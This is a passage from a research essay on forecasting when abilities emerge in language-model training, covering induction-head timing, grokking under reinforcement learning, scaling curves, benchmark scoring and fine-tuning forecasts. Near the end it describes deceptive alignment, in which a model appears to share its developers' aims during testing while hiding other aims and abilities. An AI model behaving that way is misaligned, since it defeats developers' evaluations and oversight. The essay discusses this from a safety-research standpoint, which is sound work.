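If each update covers 2,048 sequences of 8,192 tokens (16.8 million tokens in total), the fitted law predicts that induction heads would form after about 135 updates, or 2.3 billion tokens. That is about 0.015% of the way through a run of 15 trillion tokens.

These settings lie well outside the range of the fit, in which the largest updates contained 2.1 million tokens and the longest context was 2,048 tokens. Here the law also no longer reproduces the order seen in the models of Aoyama and colleagues, where accuracy on repeated tokens rises after the prefix-matching score. Its formulas give about 99 updates for accuracy and 135 for prefix matching, so at least one of them must be wrong at these settings.

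Warmup is another reason to expect a later transition. If the larger run's learning rate rises linearly over the first 1% of training, its first 135 updates equal only about one update at the peak rate, which is too little for a circuit to form. Pythia's first 400 updates were equivalent to 56 at the peak rate. The larger run would need about 1,000 updates to reach the same total, which puts the transition at 17 billion tokens. This estimate is rough because peak rates and model widths differ, but it is close to the 13 billion tokens expected if the number of updates levelled off near 800.

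The two dates differ by a factor of seven, but even the later one is only 0.11% of the way through the run. The transition researchers understand best therefore ends very early in training. The abilities that cause concern, such as planning, deception and writing malicious software, would presumably emerge much later, if at all.

### What a solvable model of a dangerous capability would need

Theorists can model the induction head because they know its circuit, the kind of repetition in the data that makes it useful, and some of the simpler competing solutions that also lower the loss. Even so, the solvable model gets the direction of the context-length effect wrong for most models trained on text.

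For an ability such as finding a flaw in unfamiliar software and writing code to exploit it, all three are missing:

- **Circuit.** Barez and colleagues describe a gap between what models can do and what researchers understand about how they do it, and warn that it may widen as models grow.
- **Data.** Counting examples of attack code in the training text would not be enough, because the skill could also draw on debugging discussions, manuals and ordinary programs.
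- **Competitor.** A model might recall known attacks, which would let it pass some tests without the general skill.

An ability like this probably also depends on many circuits that form at different times. Its test score could then rise gradually even if each circuit formed suddenly, and a theory that predicted when one circuit would form would not predict when the ability would appear.

### Abrupt gains in reinforcement learning

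After pretraining a model on text, developers usually train it further by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to problems, a program scores them, and each update makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score, or reward, often depends only on whether the final answer is correct. This changes both the objective and the data, since the model learns from text it wrote itself. There is therefore no reason to expect a timing law fitted to pretraining to hold during reinforcement learning.

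Abrupt gains do occur in this kind of training. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter language model on puzzles adapted from a computer game, in which a short program must sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. They invented the programming syntax, so the model could not have seen it in pretraining. Before this training, the model failed to solve the test puzzles even with 128 attempts at each.

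Rewarding only complete solutions from the start did not work, because the algorithm learns from differences in reward between attempts at the same problem, and every attempt failed. Sun and colleagues therefore began by rewarding the share of test cases that a program passed. After they switched to rewarding only complete solutions, the success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps, then rose suddenly to nearly 100%. They call this grokking, although unlike in the usual cases, the model was also failing on its training problems before the rise.

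A model with one parameter, θ, shows how such a plateau can arise. Suppose it solves a problem with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), and training follows the gradient of p. Then θ grows at the rate p(1 − p), and

dp/dt = p²(1 − p)²

While p is small, this is close to dp/dt = p², the form of the three-factor equation. The wait is about 1/p0, where p0 is the starting success rate. The success rate takes 108 units of time to reach one half from 1%, and about 10,000 from 0.01%. The climb from 10% to 90% takes 27 units in both cases. In this example, the plateau exists because a model that rarely succeeds has few successes to learn from, not because a circuit has to form. Common algorithms rescale the rewards within each group of attempts, which can shorten the wait, but the model still learns nothing from a group in which every attempt fails.

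*On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) analyses a one-layer transformer that has to learn an attention pattern. Each problem gives a starting state and a list of operations to apply in order, and the model receives a reward only if its final state is correct. The MLP's weights are fixed, and it can already carry out any single operation almost perfectly. The attention layer has to learn which operation comes next.

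For long lists, the gradient at the start of training is exponentially small, so the model learns them only if training also includes shorter ones. If each length is R times the one before, R determines how abrupt the progress is. When R is large, the model masters one length, performs near zero on the next for a long time and then masters that one quickly. When R is a small constant such as 2, these plateaus are much shorter.

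The theory expresses the length of these plateaus in terms of the number of possible states, d. Apart from factors that both cases share, the plateau grows as

d^(c − 1) for large R, and at most d^(c − c²/(c + R) − 1) for small R

where c is a constant that depends on the fixed MLP. The theorems require c to be sufficiently large, but c = 4 and R = 2 illustrate the difference. The exponents are then 3 and 1/3, so doubling the number of states makes the plateau eight times as long in one case and at most 1.3 times as long in the other.

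Huang and colleagues observed a similar contrast when they trained models to multiply numbers. The models improved steadily when the problems covered a gradual range of digit lengths, but when the lengths were widely spaced, they failed at the harder problems for long periods and then either improved suddenly or did not improve.

According to their theory, the model solves nearly all of the shorter problems and almost none of the longer ones during a plateau, so neither score moves. But training on the shorter problems keeps sharpening the attention pattern that the longer ones need. Measuring attention would therefore reveal progress that neither score shows, provided that researchers knew which pattern to measure.

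The theorems describe how the wait scales but do not give a number of steps for a real model, and nobody knows a real model's equivalents of c and d. The same skill could also emerge at very different times depending on the training method. Huang and colleagues prove that supervised training on every intermediate state succeeds at lengths where rewards for final answers give almost no signal at the start.

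### Smooth curves in reinforcement learning

Progress in large reinforcement-learning runs can also be smooth enough to extrapolate. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, trained models on about 53,000 mathematics problems and described the average success rate R after an amount of compute C by

R(C) = R_0 + (A − R_0)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

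Here R_0 is the starting rate, A is the eventual ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which half the gain has occurred, and B controls the steepness. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run with an 8-billion-parameter model closely predicted the results up to 100,000. For a larger model, a fit to 16,000 GPU-hours successfully predicted the results up to 45,000.

This curve is very gradual by the measure used for induction heads. If B = 1, going from 10% to 90% of the gain takes 8.9 times as much compute as reaching the halfway point. In the two-factor example, the ratio is 0.48.

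The smooth curve doesn't contradict the sudden jump that Sun and colleagues found. As with the losses on individual tokens, an average over thousands of varied problems can change smoothly even if the model learns each kind abruptly. A varied set may also give the model the gradual steps that shorten plateaus in the theory of Huang and colleagues. Khatri and colleagues also left out roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours because the fits were more stable without them, and tested the model on held-out problems from the same dataset. Their method forecasts continued improvement on a familiar kind of problem, but it can't predict when improvement will start, because any sufficiently large C_mid fits the data while the success rate stays at R_0.

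*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) supports a similarly limited claim. It fits both this curve and a simpler one that rises in proportion to the logarithm of compute. Forecasts for up to twice the compute were highly reliable in mathematics but varied more in coding and planning, where training was noisier.

### Jumps between models

Sun and colleagues saw their jump within one run. People outside a company usually see only its released models, and a large gap between two of them does not show that anything changed suddenly. If a test score rises steadily by 10 percentage points with each doubling of compute, a successor trained with 16 times as much compute will score 40 points higher. The two models may also differ in their data, reinforcement learning and tools. A theory of timing within a run does not cover most of these differences.

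Jumps within a run and between models can still be related. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) studied checkpoints of the OpenLLaMA models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. On four standard tests, the smallest model stayed at or near chance throughout training, while the two larger ones rose above it. At the same pretraining loss, models of different sizes performed similarly, so the larger models had passed through the weaker stage earlier in their own training. Someone who compared only the finished models would miss that stage and see an ability that appeared with size.

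Pretraining loss is therefore a better scale than model size for locating such a jump, but the training data also matters. A second version of OpenLLaMA, which differed from the first only in its training data, improved on two of the tests at a higher loss, with both losses measured on the same held-out text.

### From predictable loss to unpredictable scores

The average pretraining loss follows a power law in compute, and developers have relied on this for years. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI described building training methods that scaled predictably and argued that knowing a model's capabilities before training it would help with safety decisions. According to Snell and colleagues, OpenAI predicted some capabilities from models trained with a thousandth of the compute. Those abilities had already begun to improve in the smaller models, so the result does not show that anyone can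 predict when a new ability will begin.

Even scores that are already improving can be hard to forecast. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) traces the problem through the calculation of a multiple-choice score. A program takes the probability the model gives each listed answer, divides it by the total for all the listed answers, and marks the question correct if the right answer has the largest share.

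Suppose that as a model improves, the probability it gives the right answer rises from 0.02 to 0.04, while the probability it gives the only wrong answer rises from 0.01 to 0.05. The model has become better at predicting the right answer, but that answer's share of the two has fallen from 67% to 44%, so the program now marks the question wrong. A forecast of the score therefore has to predict the probabilities of the wrong answers as well as the right one.

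Schaeffer and colleagues measured how much benchmark scoring weakens the link between training compute and performance, using five families of models and 12 benchmarks. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the log-probability of the right answer had a correlation above 0.75 with compute for about 90% of the questions. When the probability of the right answer was divided by the total probability of the listed answers, this held for only about 40%, and accuracy was even less predictable. The Brier score, which gives partial credit for probabilities, did not fix this. They also cite work in which combining dozens of benchmarks gave clearer trends. A combined score is useful for tracking general progress, but it doesn't show which ability will appear next.

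This difficulty would remain even if a solvable model predicted exactly when a circuit starts to raise the probability of the right answer, because the score would also depend on whatever raises the probabilities of the wrong answers.

### Revealing an ability early by fine-tuning

Snell and colleagues tried to forecast abilities that a model does not yet show. They describe few-shot accuracy as flat until the pretraining loss L falls to a threshold E, after which it improves in a straight line:

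accuracy = A · max(E − L, 0) + B

Here B is the score at chance and A is the slope. Fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of the task, moves the threshold to weaker models, and more examples move it further. With D examples, the threshold is approximately

E(D) = k · (ln D)^α + C

where k, α and C come from fitting the fine-tuned models' results. Reducing D to the handful of examples in a few-shot prompt then gives a forecast for models without fine-tuning.

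Using only checkpoints of the 3-billion-parameter model, the researchers predicted the threshold to within 0.1 nats on all four tests. They then left out the later checkpoints to see how early the method would have worked. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, it succeeded with 4.3 times less compute than the ability required. The factor was 3.9 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 2.3 and 1.9 on the other two tests. These forecasts were retrospective, since the larger models already existed, and on GSM8K one forecast failed between two that succeeded.

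They also made a forecast they could not check. The Llama 2 models, with up to 70 billion parameters, solved almost none of the problems in APPS, a difficult programming test. The method predicted that a larger model of the same kind would start to succeed at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. The loss at that point would be only about 0.15 nats lower than the 70-billion-parameter model's, and the earlier tests counted an error of up to 0.1 nats as a success. At the rate implied by this forecast, an error of 0.1 nats would change the predicted model size by a factor of nearly three.

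Fine-tuning is still the most relevant of these methods for safety, because it needs examples of a task but no knowledge of a circuit. If a fourfold lead applied within the 15-trillion-token run described above, fine-tuning checkpoints from the first quarter could give warning of an ability due at the end. But Snell and colleagues don't know why fine-tuning moves the threshold. It might speed up a change inside the model or reveal an ability already there. They also warn that the method may work less well for models acting as agents that have to combine many skills.

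Solvable models might help explain the shift. In experiments, supplying parts of an induction circuit from the start shortened or removed the plateau, and fine-tuning might work similarly by supplying a missing part. If so, fine-tuning would give a good forecast only when pretraining was about to supply the same part.

The table compares these forecasting methods by how far ahead they have worked.

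| Method | Must the ability already be visible? | Demonstrated lead |
|---|---|---|
| Law fitted to training settings (Aoyama and colleagues) | No | Predicts before training starts, but only for induction heads |
| Benchmark trends in the GPT-4 report | Yes | 1,000 times the compute |
| Reinforcement-learning curve (Khatri and colleagues) | Yes | 2 to 2.8 times the compute |
| Fine-tuning (Snell and colleagues) | No | 1.9 to 4.3 times the compute |
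| Solvable reinforcement-learning model (Huang and colleagues) | No | None in number of steps |

### Better theory or more frequent tests

Frequent testing can detect a sudden gain in an ability without a theory of that ability. A developer trains a very large model once, with one random seed, so even a good theory may give only probabilities for when a change will happen. If the developer tests every 100 steps and the tests cover the ability, a sudden gain can go unnoticed for at most 100 steps.

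The amount of testing needed depends on the question. Khatri and colleagues tested their models every 100 steps by generating 16 answers to each of 1,000 problems. Their basic setup used 768 answers per training step, so testing added about 21% to the number of answers generated. Checking whether an ability has begun to appear takes far fewer answers. If a model succeeds 1% of the time, 300 attempts give a 95% chance of seeing at least one success, and that is 0.4% of the answers used in 100 steps of training.

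More attempts can also give earlier warning. In the one-parameter model, the success rate reaches one half about 108 units of time after it reaches 1%, and about 1,000 units after it reaches 0.1%. Detecting the lower rate takes ten times as many attempts and gives nearly ten times as much warning. This success rate is a progress measure that requires no knowledge of the circuit, although a real model could follow a different curve.

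Barez and colleagues argue that standard behavioural safety measures are not robust to failures such as deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims during training or testing but actually has others. If a model hides an ability, its measured success rate will be misleading however often the developer tests it. This is a good reason to measure a model's internals, but a theory of timing helps only if it identifies which internals to measure.

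*Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) gives a broader reason to study jumps in small models. It notes that grokking does not match what usually happens in large-scale training, where performance on new examples closely follows performance on the training examples, but argues that a surprising jump is still a reason to look for measures that capture the steady improvement underneath. Howe's work on induction is an example, since the rule worked best when it combined an internal measurement with a simple copying test.

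For now, to avoid being surprised by a dangerous ability, developers will probably gain more from frequent tests and from fine-tuning checkpoints than from formulas that predict when circuits form. Theory may be more useful for making training predictable than for predicting when jumps will happen. If Huang and colleagues are right about the gaps between difficulty levels, a developer could reduce the risk of a sudden gain by including problems of intermediate difficulty. Researchers could test this on Sun and colleagues' puzzles by adding easier versions in small increments of difficulty and checking whether the 450-step plateau disappears.
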